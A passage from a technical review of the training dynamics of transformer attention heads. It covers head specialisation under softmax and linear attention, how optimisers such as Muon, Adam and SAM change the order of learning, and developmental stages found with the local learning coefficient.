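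Higher-order terms then equalise the magnitudes of $\omega$ across all non-dummy heads. In the experiments, these magnitudes first rose and then fell, while the value weights kept growing. A smaller $\omega$ with a larger $\mu$ leaves the step size unchanged but brings the pair closer to exact gradient descent. The final $\omega$ depends somewhat on the learning rate and the length of training, because the loss is almost flat along this direction.

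The layer works on all five input directions from the beginning, and the balance between heads develops over these stages.

### Unequal variances and overlapping tasks

With equal variances, the experiment couldn't show whether softmax heads separate principal components, so He and colleagues also trained a two-head layer on correlated inputs, where coordinates $i$ and $j$ had covariance $0.5^{|i-j|}$. These inputs have unequal variances along their principal components, all between 1/3 and 3.

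The heads again had opposite signs. Their key-query matrices were no longer multiples of the identity, and resembled the matrix

$$\left[\left(1+\tfrac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) + D\sigma^2}{N}\,I\right]^{-1}.$$

Without noise, this is the correction that Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved best for linear attention. The match under softmax is a conjecture, which He and colleagues support by comparing the matrices visually. If the conjecture is right, both heads contain the correction for every principal component, and neither specialises in a single component.

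The rank of the heads matters here as much as softmax does. In linear attention, too, a full-rank head learns all the components, and a rank-one head can hold only one. Rank-one softmax heads could in principle each take one component and still cancel the average output, because a head can flip the signs of its value weight and key together. The final value weights of the four-head linear layer, 1.31, 1.43, 1.61 and 1.95, give a rough illustration. If softmax heads used them with all signs positive, the average outputs would add up to $6.3\,\bar{y}$, with a mean square of about 1.28, which is more than the initial loss. If the two middle weights were negative, the total would be only $0.22\,\bar{y}$. The loss curves cannot show whether the softmax runs by Zhang and colleagues ended in such an arrangement.

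He and colleagues also trained layers on two outputs with overlapping inputs. The first four of six inputs determined one output, and the last four determined the other. The result depended on the number of heads:

- One head served both outputs and gave more weight to the two shared inputs.
- Two heads formed a single opposite pair that served both outputs, again with more weight on the shared inputs.
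- Three heads gave different patterns in repeated runs. In one case, a head was positive for one output and negative for the other.
- Four heads split into two groups, one for each output, and each group contained its own opposite pair.

When training started from random weights, each output got its own pair of heads if there were enough heads, and otherwise the outputs shared them. This differs from the result of one head per task, but the two results are not directly comparable because the tasks studied by Chen and colleagues do not overlap.

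### A shared phase before the heads separate

Softmax heads can also learn the same thing for a while before they specialise. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed this in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, using a task where one vector, at a random position in a sequence, carries a signal and the others are pure noise. The layer has to output the vector with the signal. Unlike in-context regression, the task has no input-output pairs and no linear rule to infer. Each head compares every position with a single trained query vector, which does not depend on the input. The layer averages the heads' outputs with equal weight and, in its basic form, has no trained value weights.

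The signal is a combination of a few fixed directions, with coefficients that vary between sequences. The simplest version has two directions, one with a constant coefficient and one whose coefficient changes sign at random, so the average signal lies entirely along the first direction. At the start of training, the gradient for every head points along the first direction, and all heads learn it together in a time that does not depend on the dimension $D$ of the vectors.

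The heads separate only when they begin to learn the direction whose sign changes. A random vector in $D$ dimensions has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt{D}$ with any fixed direction. If the overlap grows exponentially, it takes a time proportional to $\ln\sqrt{D}$ to become large. Sagitova and colleagues proved that specialisation begins after a time of order $\log D$ if the average signal and the initial weights are small enough. In a run with $D = 10^4$, two heads and sequences of ten vectors, the heads started to learn the constant direction at about time 1 and separated at about time 10. The separation time varied between runs because it depends on the initial overlaps.

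If the average signal is zero, there is no shared phase and the heads stay near their starting point for longer. They then learn the directions one after another, beginning with the one whose coefficient varies most. This order resembles the one in which linear attention learns principal components, but it depends on the covariance of the hidden coefficients rather than that of the inputs. Sagitova and colleagues prove the beginning of this sequence and rely on a heuristic argument and numerical solutions for the later steps.

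Learning each new direction involves many heads. With two directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ and four heads, two heads first align with $e_1$ and the other two with $-e_1$. Each pair then splits along $e_2$, so the heads end up at the four combinations $\pm e_1 \pm e_2$. Every head therefore learns a mixture of directions, and a drop in the loss does not correspond to the growth of one head.

The mixtures depend on softmax normalising each head separately. A head's attention weights always sum to one, even when nothing in the sequence matches its vector, so a poorly aligned head adds noise. Sagitova and colleagues also tested Bayes-softmax, which divides by the sum over all heads, so a head with low scores contributes almost nothing. Bayes-softmax heads tended to learn single directions. The researchers saw the same difference when the hidden signals were images of handwritten digits, where ordinary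 softmax heads blended several digits and Bayes-softmax heads showed distinct ones.

### Competition followed by cooperation

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found a different kind of shared phase in next-token prediction. In their main example, the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens, which form three groups of four with decreasing influence. The rule linking each group to the next token is the same in every sequence, so the network stores it in its weights instead of inferring a new rule from each prompt, as in-context regression requires. A head specialises here by attending to particular positions.

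Yüksel and colleagues trained a single-block transformer with three heads, starting with nearly uniform attention. At training time 60, all three heads attended mainly to the group with the most influence. By time 300, one head had moved to the next group while two remained on the first. At time 1,000, each head attended to its own group. They call the early phase competitive, because the heads all learn from the same positions, and the later phase cooperative.

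The change was also visible in the full transformer's predictions. During training, they came close to those of a transformer that could see only the last 4 tokens, then one that could see the last 8, and finally one that could see the last 12. At each stage, the full transformer had therefore learned both which tokens to attend to and how to use them.

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler regression problem with fixed rules, in which each head's attention depends only on position. If identical heads start with weights that favour the strongest position, all $h$ of them converge to it, and each supplies $1/h$ of the required value matrix. If the heads instead start with a small difference $\epsilon$, they stay close to this shared path for at least a time proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, and separate only after the difference has grown, as in the single-location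 task.

When a head moves from one position to the next, its value matrix begins to learn the rule for the new position while its attention is still mostly on the old one, so it applies the new rule to the wrong token. The remaining heads develop a negative component in their value matrices that cancels this error, and the component fades as the departing head shifts its attention. Yüksel and colleagues found the same negative component in the transformer trained on the original task, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the stepwise loss alone.

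The theorems cover separate parts of this path. For the departure, they show that the head reaches the next position if its starting weights already favour that position, in a simplified system where the other heads adjust quickly. None of them covers the whole sequence starting from random weights.

In two experiments with a reduced model, the stages depended on the initial attention weights and the relative influence of the three groups. When the weights started at exactly zero, the heads were symmetric and the model never learned more than the first pattern. When all three groups had equal influence, the model learned one pattern and then the other two together, in two stages instead of three.

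### How the outcomes differ

| Model and task | What a head aligns with | What the other heads do | What sets the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one linear attention, in-context regression (Zhang and colleagues) | One principal component of the inputs | Stay inactive until later | Mainly the eigenvalues |
| Softmax, several outputs with separate inputs (Chen and colleagues) | The inputs for one output | Stay small on that output | Strength and noise of each output |
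| Full-rank softmax, in-context regression (He and colleagues) | All input directions, with a positive or negative sign | Grow together, apart from dummy heads | No sequence of directions |
| Softmax, finding the vector with a signal (Sagitova and colleagues) | The average signal, then a mixture of directions | Move together, then divide | Average signal first, then the most variable directions |
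| Softmax, next token from fixed positions (Yüksel and colleagues) | One group of earlier positions | Learn the strongest group, then compensate when one head leaves | Influence of each group |

Where learning happens in steps, the model learns stronger features first. Strength means the variance of the inputs for in-context regression and the influence of a group of positions for next-token prediction. Sagitova and colleagues also note that redundant heads add noise in their task unless the normalisation can suppress them, whereas such heads are asymptotically harmless for in-context regression.

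Whether heads first learn the same thing may depend on what they output before they have learned where to attend. A linear head outputs almost nothing at first, while a softmax head outputs an average. In the tasks studied by Sagitova and Yüksel and their colleagues, this average gives every head an immediate gradient towards the same feature. For in-context regression, the average only adds error, and the heads learn to cancel it.

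This explanation is an inference from the separate analyses, but a simple experiment could test it. If the inputs in the regression task had a nonzero mean, the average output in the prompt would correlate with the right answer. Softmax heads that start near zero should then all learn to use that average together before they specialise. The same heads trained on zero-mean inputs should not go through this phase.

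## How the optimiser and the training data change the sequence

Almost all the results so far assume gradient descent with small steps. Developers of large language models mostly use other optimisers, which rescale the gradient before each update. With one of these optimisers, the same attention layer, trained on the same data from equally small weights, learns all its heads at once. The training data also affect the sequence, since they determine the eigenvalues and therefore the waiting times.

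### Muon and spectral gradient descent

Muon is an optimiser from 2024 that is now used for large models, including DeepSeek-V4. The gradient on each weight matrix has a singular value decomposition $PSR^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the size of the gradient along each direction. Muon discards $S$ and updates the weights with $PR^\top$, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If a gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.01, gradient descent moves the weights a thousand times further along the first direction than along the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

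The full optimiser also averages gradients over recent steps. It approximates the decomposition because computing it exactly at every step would be too slow. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version for theoretical work, leaves out the averaging and uses the exact decomposition.

Near a saddle, the gradient is tiny but a spectral update is still full-sized, so the slow growth that causes plateaus under gradient descent disappears.

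### All heads grow together

Dragutinović and colleagues analysed how linear attention with rank-one heads trains under spectral gradient descent. As in their proof for gradient flow, they assumed that the model has as many heads as input dimensions and that each head $j$ starts out tiny and aligned with eigenvector $e_j$.

Stack the keys of all heads in one matrix. In a long prompt, the singular values of its gradient are $\lambda_j^2v_j^2(1-\lambda_jv_j^3)$, one for each head, and the query and value matrices have the same ones. Spectral gradient descent replaces each of them with 1 until it reaches zero:

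$$\frac{dv_j}{dt} = 1 \quad\text{while}\quad \lambda_j v_j^3 < 1,$$

$$\text{so}\qquad v_j(t) = \min\!\left(t,\ \lambda_j^{-1/3}\right).$$

All heads grow at the same constant rate, and head $j$ finishes after a time proportional to $\lambda_j^{-1/3}$. For eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.1, the weaker direction takes about 1.6 times as long as the stronger one. Under gradient descent, the $1/\lambda^2$ rule of thumb gives a ratio of 16. The $\lambda_j^{-1/3}$ result also does not depend on the initial size, whereas halving that size would double every wait under gradient flow.

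With 31 examples per prompt, the finishing times for the four eigenvalues are 1.31, 1.43, 1.61 and 1.95, which equal the final sizes of the heads. When the first head finishes, the other three directions already have 77%, 54% and 30% of their final strengths. By the loss formula, the error is then about 0.22, compared with 0.64 on the plateau after the first drop under gradient descent. The loss curve still starts nearly flat, because the layer's output grows as $t^3$, but it has no later plateaus.

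Under Muon, the directions that need smaller final weights finish first. Here those are the stronger directions, but in other models the order is reversed. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies Muon without momentum on a task in which the product of two weight matrices has to match a target matrix. Each singular value of the weights grows by the same amount per step, and a direction of strength $s$ needs weights of size $\sqrt{s}$, so the weakest directions finish first.

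### What happens without the alignment assumption

Under gradient flow, heads with small random initial weights turn towards the strongest unlearned eigenvector, so assuming aligned heads is fairly harmless. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that this justification fails for spectral gradient descent, because a head's key and query grow equally fast along all eigenvectors. Rhee and colleagues did find early alignment from small random weights, but in their model whole matrices align. The singular vectors of the product of the weight matrices line up with those of the target, but the hidden units can still be rotated among themselves.

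The same freedom exists in attention as long as all value weights are equal. Suppose every value weight is $v$, and the rows of $K$ and $Q$ are the stacked keys and queries. The layer's combined matrix is then $vK^\top Q$, which does not change when the same rotation mixes the rows of both $K$ and $Q$. The layer can therefore learn the right function without any head aligning with a single principal component.

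In simulations that started from small random weights, Dragutinović and colleagues still saw simultaneous learning with two and three heads. The optimisers differed most clearly in a layer with 20 heads and two input dimensions, where gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required and spectral gradient descent activated all 20. Because the architecture and data were the same, the tendency to activate few heads comes from the optimiser.

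The theorem applies the spectral update only to matrices of the weights relevant to the task. This simplification doesn't affect gradient descent, but it changes a spectral update, which depends on how the weights are grouped into matrices. When the researchers used the full weight matrices, the heads again grew together. For the same reason, results in practice may depend on whether developers apply Muon to all heads stacked together, as is usual, or to each head separately.

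### Noise can restore the order

The theory for Muon assumes exact gradients, but practical training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the resulting noise can bring back sequential learning.

For a single direction, the spectral update keeps only the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.4 both give an update of 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, added before taking the sign, often makes the smaller gradient negative, so its average update is only 0.08. The larger gradient's average update is 0.31. The ratio of these averages is 3.9, close to the original ratio of 4, so the average update is again roughly proportional to the gradient.

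Jacobs and Burkholz carried this calculation through for two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs and aligned weights. If $u$ is the learned part of a mode of strength $s$, the three methods give, up to rescalings of time:

| Method | Growth of $u$ | Which modes finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | $u(s-u)$ | Strong ones, after long separate waits |
| Spectral flow, exact gradients | $\sqrt{u}$ until $u=s$ | Weak ones |
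| Spectral flow, large noise | $\sqrt{u}\,(s-u)$ | Strong ones, with much shorter gaps |

The noise restores the order but not the long plateaus, because $\sqrt{u}$ is much larger than $u$ near zero. In the researchers' simulation with real mini-batches, the delays were more pronounced than in this theory. They suggest this may be because their model assumes the noise is equally strong in all directions. In the theory, more layers also lengthen the gaps.

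In larger models, they measured effective rank at the end of training, which estimates how many directions carry substantial weight. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches led to lower effective rank, and the key-query product's effective rank was roughly 42% higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, a fourfold increase in batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate increased with the batch. These results fit a preference for simpler solutions under noise, but they don't show the order in which the models learned anything. The calculation doesn't cover attention heads either, so it is unclear how small a batch would have to be for heads to separate again.

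### A test with number cycles

If Muon trains all heads at once, related patterns might end up in separate heads instead of sharing one mechanism. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a two-layer softmax transformer with two heads per layer. Each training sequence moves around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. Starting from 1, a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The model predicts the next number at every position.

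The training set contained skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. A model that had learned what forward and backward skips have in common should also handle −2. After training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the transformer predicted sequences with a skip of −2 nearly as well as those with a skip of 2. The transformer trained with Muon did poorly on skips of −2, although it had learned the skips in its training set. In the SGD model, the weights were effectively low-rank and one head contributed more than the other, whereas the Muon model used both heads more equally. The difference in generalisation persisted with three or four heads per layer, and when the researchers held out −1 instead of −2.

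In further experiments, SGD also failed on the unseen skip when the researchers added layer normalisation or feedforward layers, or switched to cross-entropy loss, all of which practical language models use. It failed too when they reduced the rank of the heads from 12 to 8 or 4. Muon still failed when each layer had only one head, so dividing the work between heads cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a small transformer finds a shared rule, but not that SGD would find more general rules in a large one.

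A simpler experiment on a linear network without attention supports the same idea. The network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, connected through a shared hidden layer, and the same mapping applied to every pair. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. With SGD, the hidden layer reached an approximate rank of four, the lowest that can express the mapping, and the network worked on the unseen pairs. With spectral gradient descent, the network learned the training pairs perfectly, but its hidden layer had a higher effective rank and it failed on the unseen pairs. Each update used 14 samples, so small batches do not always restore the behaviour of gradient descent.

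### Adam

Adam rescales the gradient separately for every weight. Theorists often replace it with sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If the eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes and each head starts aligned with one of them, the gradient matrices in the derivation for Muon are diagonal. Taking the sign of each entry then has the same effect as setting the singular values to 1, and all heads grow at the same rate. For eigenvectors in other directions, sign gradient descent and Muon differ, and the simple derivation no longer works.

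Dragutinović and colleagues describe the same equivalence for diagonal linear networks and conclude that Adam, too, loses the simplicity bias of gradient descent. In the number-cycle test, Adam and its variant AdamW also failed on the unseen skip. The researchers did not train the linear attention layer with Adam, so they could not directly compare how its heads develop under the two methods.

Training can still pass through stages in other attention models. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024) identifies four stages on a noisy classification task, after which training loss is low but test loss is high, and reports similar behaviour for Adam. These stages describe how the signal and noise in the data affect the weights, rather than heads becoming active one by one.

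Adam does not remove all plateaus. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four heads to find the relevant token in a long sequence and apply a fixed linear rule to it. Under Adam, the loss still had a plateau followed by a sharp drop, and replacing Adam with SGD made the plateau substantially longer. Part of this plateau comes from softmax attention, which initially spreads its weight over the whole sequence, so the relevant token has little influence on the output.

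### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. The aim is to find a solution around which the loss stays low.

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues applied this method to the ansatz for a single growing head. For small weights they obtained

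$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\,\lambda^2 v .$$

The first term is the same as under gradient descent. The second comes from the uphill step, which reduces the head's value, key and query by $\rho/\sqrt3$ each. The growth rate at the shifted point is $\lambda^2(v-\rho/\sqrt3)^2$, and the published equation keeps the first two terms of the square's expansion.

According to the equation, a head smaller than $2\rho/\sqrt3$ has a negative growth rate, so it would shrink towards zero and never learn its direction. The theorem that compares SAM with gradient descent excludes this case by requiring $\rho < \frac{\sqrt3}{2}\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the initial size of a head. If heads start at 0.01, $\rho$ has to be below 0.0087.

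A short calculation (not a published result) shows that the shrinking comes from the approximation. The full square is never negative, so an aligned head with positive weights does not shrink. If it starts above $\rho/\sqrt3$, it grows, but more slowly than under gradient descent. If it starts below, it grows slowly towards $\rho/\sqrt3$ but never passes it. A large $\rho$ can therefore still prevent a small head from becoming active. The calculation assumes that no other head contributes to the gradient. Such contributions would make the uphill step for this head smaller.

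### How much more even is the sequence under SAM?

To measure how evenly training time is divided among the directions, Gangavarapu and colleagues took the time $t_i$ that each direction needs in its early phase and computed the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{t_i}{\sum_j t_j}.$$

The entropy is highest when all the times are equal, reaching 1.39 for four directions. They proved that the entropy is higher under SAM than under gradient descent when all heads start at the same size and $\rho$ satisfies the condition above.

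The theorem does not say how large the difference is, but the formulas behind it do. Suppose that heads start at 0.01, that $\rho$ is half the permitted maximum, and that the early phase ends when a head reaches half of its final size in a long prompt. The times, in units of $\tau$, are then:

| Eigenvalue | Gradient descent | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 616 | 857 |
| 0.3 | 1,096 | 1,525 |
| 0.2 | 2,471 | 3,436 |
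| 0.1 | 9,907 | 13,770 |

With SAM, the model learns every direction about 39% more slowly, but the ratio of the last learning time to the first only falls from 16.09 to 16.06. The entropy rises by 0.0004, from 0.888. With or without SAM, the learning times are proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, apart from a small correction for the final size of each head, and SAM changes their ratio only through that correction. Under the theorem's assumptions, the ratio cannot fall below 16.

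Gangavarapu and colleagues also compared the methods in 25 independent runs with random initial weights. Under SAM, the drops in the loss were more evenly spaced and the median test loss was lower. If those runs also began with very small weights, the theorem is too weak to explain a visible difference in spacing. It leaves out how much the remaining heads grow during earlier plateaus, which could matter more. The lower test loss also needs another explanation, because Gangavarapu and colleagues show that SAM and gradient descent have the same resting points in their approximation.

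For merged key-query weights, the same paper derives the opposite effect, a slightly faster escape from the first plateau. The derivation applies the uphill step only to the value weights. If the step also reduced the merged matrices, early growth would slow there too. In any case, the loss drops only once with merged attention, so there is no sequence of drops to even out.

### Showing the late-learned examples more often

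The eigenvalues describe the training data, so changing the data can also change the waits. If the input variance along the weakest direction in the four-head run doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the wait before a head of a given size learned that direction would be a quarter as long. The best final weights would also change, because the layer would be solving a slightly different task.

Gangavarapu and colleagues applied this idea to language models. When they fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, a variant of SAM took about six times as long as AdamW and used twice the memory. They therefore tried to even out learning with less time and memory by repeating the examples that a model learns late.

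To find these examples, they briefly trained a small model, Pythia-70M, on a collection of 262,000 mathematical instructions and answers. They recorded its loss on each example at five checkpoints and sorted the examples into two groups by these losses. The group with the higher average loss contained about 38% of the data. They then fine-tuned four larger models with AdamW, either on the original data or with this group upsampled, and averaged the accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

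| Model | Original data | Late-learned examples upsampled | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5% | 55.7% | 2% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 6% |
| Gemma3-1B | 17.3% | 20.5% | 18% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.5% | 58.0% | 3% |

The weakest model had the 18% gain, which amounts to 3.2 percentage points. Some individual scores fell. For example, Phi-2's accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 60.2% to 58.0%. With Muon instead of AdamW, upsampling raised Phi-2's average from 57.2% to 58.0%.

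The additional training steps probably did not cause the improvement, because the choice of examples mattered. In a control experiment with Llama, upsampling the same number of random examples gave 28.3%, almost the same as no upsampling. Upsampling easy examples lowered the average to 26.6%.

The link to attention heads is much weaker. Nobody measured whether the heads or internal features of these models developed more evenly. An example can have a high loss because it requires several steps of reasoning or has an unusual format, and neither has a known counterpart among the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The theory of SAM on linear attention motivated the experiment, but the results would fit equally well with the simpler explanation that models improve with more training on examples they have not yet learned.

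### Uneven data can also help

When the total input variance is fixed, making the data more even can delay the start of learning, because the strongest directions become weaker, but it speeds up learning of the weakest directions. With a total variance of 1, four equal directions would each have an eigenvalue of 0.25. By the $1/\lambda^2$ guide, the first wait would be about 2.6 times as long as in the four-head run, and the wait for the last direction would be about one-sixth as long.

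Zucchet and colleagues found a related trade-off in their token-finding task, where making one vector appear often as the relevant token shortened the plateau but slowed learning in the long run. They first analysed a simplified model with one attention pattern and one weight matrix. The weight matrix starts learning first, but slowly, because attention is spread evenly over the sequence. Attention can improve only once the weight matrix has made some progress, and from then on each speeds up the other. When one vector was repeated often, the weight matrix learned the rule for that vector early. Attention then shifted to the relevant position, which sped up learning for all other vectors, and the plateau was shorter even on test data without the repeated vector.

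Repeating the relevant token within a sequence shortened the plateau in both models. In the simplified model, the plateau's length was almost exactly proportional to the length of the sequence and inversely proportional to the number of repetitions, so doubling the repetitions roughly halved it. In the more realistic model, a transformer trained with Adam, doubling the repetitions shortened the plateau by a little over 40%.

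### Does simplicity bias help?

Dragutinović and colleagues treat the loss of simplicity bias as a drawback of Muon, while Gangavarapu and colleagues attribute SAM's good results partly to a reduction in the same bias. Both papers start from Zhang and colleagues' analysis of linear attention, which can't settle the disagreement because every order of learning leads to the same best function if the regression layer trains for long enough. The order matters there only if training stops early, when gradient descent leaves the weak directions unlearned.

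The bias can affect the final solution when several solutions fit the training data. In the linear network with seven sources, the shared solution and the memorised one had the same training loss, and gradient descent found the shared one. Jacobs and Burkholz report a similar case in a regression problem where only five coefficients should be nonzero. Sign descent with exact gradients reached a low training loss but left many coefficients nonzero and estimated the true ones with a large error. Small batches or added noise led to the correct sparse solution.

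But the strongest feature in the data may be the wrong one to learn, or a rare feature may be important. According to earlier work cited by Dragutinović and colleagues, Muon is better than gradient descent at learning rare classes in imbalanced data. In their own experiment, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with one extra bright pixel in each image whose position revealed the answer. A network that relies on the pixel fails on ordinary images. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without it. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD, because SGD's preference for the strongest feature now led it to rely on the pixel.

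This experiment suggests that the bias helps when the strongest features are also the ones that generalise. In regression, the variance of the inputs determines a feature's strength, but it does not predict whether the feature will remain useful on new data.

Another version of the number-cycle test gives the most direct evidence that the order itself can matter. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the transformer with AdamW but unfroze its weights gradually, one head after another and a few key and query weights at a time within each head. The model then did better on the unseen skip than with ordinary AdamW, though its success varied greatly with the learning rate. Introducing the training skips one after another did not help when the model was trained with Muon.

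## Stages in full transformers trained on in-context regression

A full transformer has several attention layers, each followed by a feedforward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and it rescales its activations between steps. Nobody has solved the training equations of such a model, even for in-context regression. Researchers instead save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and measure them to look for stages.

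In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a softmax transformer trained on in-context regression, with two layers, four heads per layer and 51,717 weights. Each prompt had eight input-output pairs, with four-dimensional inputs and noise of variance 0.125 in the outputs. The model predicted every output from the pairs before it. They trained it with Adam for 500,000 steps, from five random seeds. The loss curve has two clear boundaries, which would divide training into three stages. The researchers found five stages by estimating, at each checkpoint, how many of the model's weights effectively matter.

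### The local learning coefficient

In the two-weight example, the loss $(1-ab)^2$ is zero at $a=b=1$ and everywhere else on the curve $ab=1$. The model has two weights, but only one combination of them affects the loss near this minimum. The local learning coefficient measures this kind of redundancy.

Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value shrinks roughly like a power of $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. That power is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is $w^2$, the region is $|w|<\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the coefficient is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions add up, so a model with $d$ weights has a coefficient of $d/2$ if each weight has its own quadratic term. In the two-weight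 example, the coefficient is 1/2 instead of 1. Steepness doesn't affect the coefficient, because the region for $100w^2$ is narrower than the one for $w^2$ but shrinks at the same rate.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in 51,717 dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues instead estimated how much the loss rises when the weights wander a little around a checkpoint $w^*$. They sampled weights from the distribution

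$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell(w)}{T} - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right), \qquad C \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*)}{T},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $T$ is a small temperature, $\gamma$ keeps the samples near the checkpoint and $C$ is the estimated coefficient. In a quadratic direction the average loss rises by $T/2$, and in a quartic one by $T/4$, so dividing by $T$ gives the right contributions.

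To draw the samples, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, in which every step moves the weights down the gradient, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. They started ten chains at each checkpoint, ran each for 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. The step size and the strength of the pull need care, because the chain explores too little if the steps are too small and drifts to a region of lower loss if the pull is too weak.

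A more basic problem is that the theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates were stable with a strong enough pull, but it is an open question why they should be meaningful away from a minimum.

The researchers estimated the coefficient at 190 checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time reached zero. The boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and how close to zero the slope must be to count as zero. Once these are fixed, the procedure is automatic, and it found the same five stages with all five seeds.

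### What changes from LR1 to LR5

The numbers below are from one of the five runs. LR stands for linear regression.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21 | Learns to answer close to zero for every prompt |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12 | Becomes less accurate on unusually large inputs |
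| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44 | Remains fragile on large inputs |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +4 | No significant change found |

During LR1 the transformer learns to predict roughly zero, which is the best strategy for a model that ignores the examples. Linear attention with small initial weights does this from the start. By the end of LR1, the transformer's average squared prediction fell to about 0.1, less than the variance of the noise.

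Most of the improvement comes in LR2, and it is uneven. When predictions from few examples first improve, predictions from many examples temporarily get worse. After about 23,000 steps, the gain in accuracy between the fourth and eighth predictions stabilises, while the gain between the first and fourth keeps growing for the rest of training.

Several parts of the network also become simpler near the end of LR2. The inputs and outputs initially occupy five directions in the model's internal space, four for the inputs and one for the outputs. One of the five shrinks until it accounts for 2.9% of the variation, compared with roughly 24% for each of the others, so the inputs and outputs end up sharing four directions. Some heads settle on attention patterns that no longer depend on the prompt's content. Hoogland and colleagues identified heads that attend to previous inputs, heads that attend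 to previous outputs, and a head that attends to the preceding position.

These roles are positional, unlike those of heads in one-layer linear attention, where each column contains both an input and its output. Here inputs and outputs occupy separate positions, so the transformer has to match each input with its output before it can do regression.

In LR3 and LR4 the main change is in layer normalisation, which rescales the activations and then multiplies each coordinate by a trained weight. Many of these weights go to zero in the last normalisation step, so the model computes its prediction from only a few of its 64 coordinates. During LR4 many weights also go to zero in earlier parts of the network, especially just before the first attention layer. Training included no penalty on large weights that would explain this.

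When a normalisation weight is zero, the later weights that multiply that coordinate have little or no effect on the output. This would lower the local learning coefficient, as observed. But the argument requires the normalisation weights to be exactly zero, and in practice they only become small. The researchers also did not establish how much of the decrease comes from these changes.

The loss curve shows where LR1 and LR2 end, but not the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000 steps. Curvature measures based on the loss's second derivatives revealed only one of the four boundaries. These measures depend mostly on the few steepest directions, whereas the local learning coefficient also responds to weights that no longer matter.

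### A general solution that gives way to a memorised one

Every prompt in that experiment had a new task vector. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, instead drew the task vectors from a fixed list. The list contained between one and 32,768 vectors, depending on the run, and they added a run with unlimited new tasks. Their transformer had the same basic design but 2.65 million weights. Each prompt contained 16 examples with eight-dimensional inputs.

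A model trained on a fixed list can use either of two strategies. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, works for any task:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y .$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, $Y$ lists their outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The alternative is to memorise the task vectors $w_1, w_2, \dots$ on the list and average them according to how well each fits the examples:

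$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j p_j w_j}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad p_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n (y_n - w_j\cdot x_n)^2\right).$$

Suppose the list contains only $(1,2)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the prompt has one example, with input $(1,0)$ and output 1. The first task fits perfectly and the second is off by 2, so the memorising method assigns almost all the probability to $(1,2)$. For a query input of $(0,1)$ it predicts 2, which is correct if the prompt came from that task. Ridge regression predicts 0 because the example gives no information about the second coordinate. But if the prompt came from a new task with vector $(1,-1)$, the correct answer is −1, and ridge regression's prediction of 0 is closer than the memorising method's 2.

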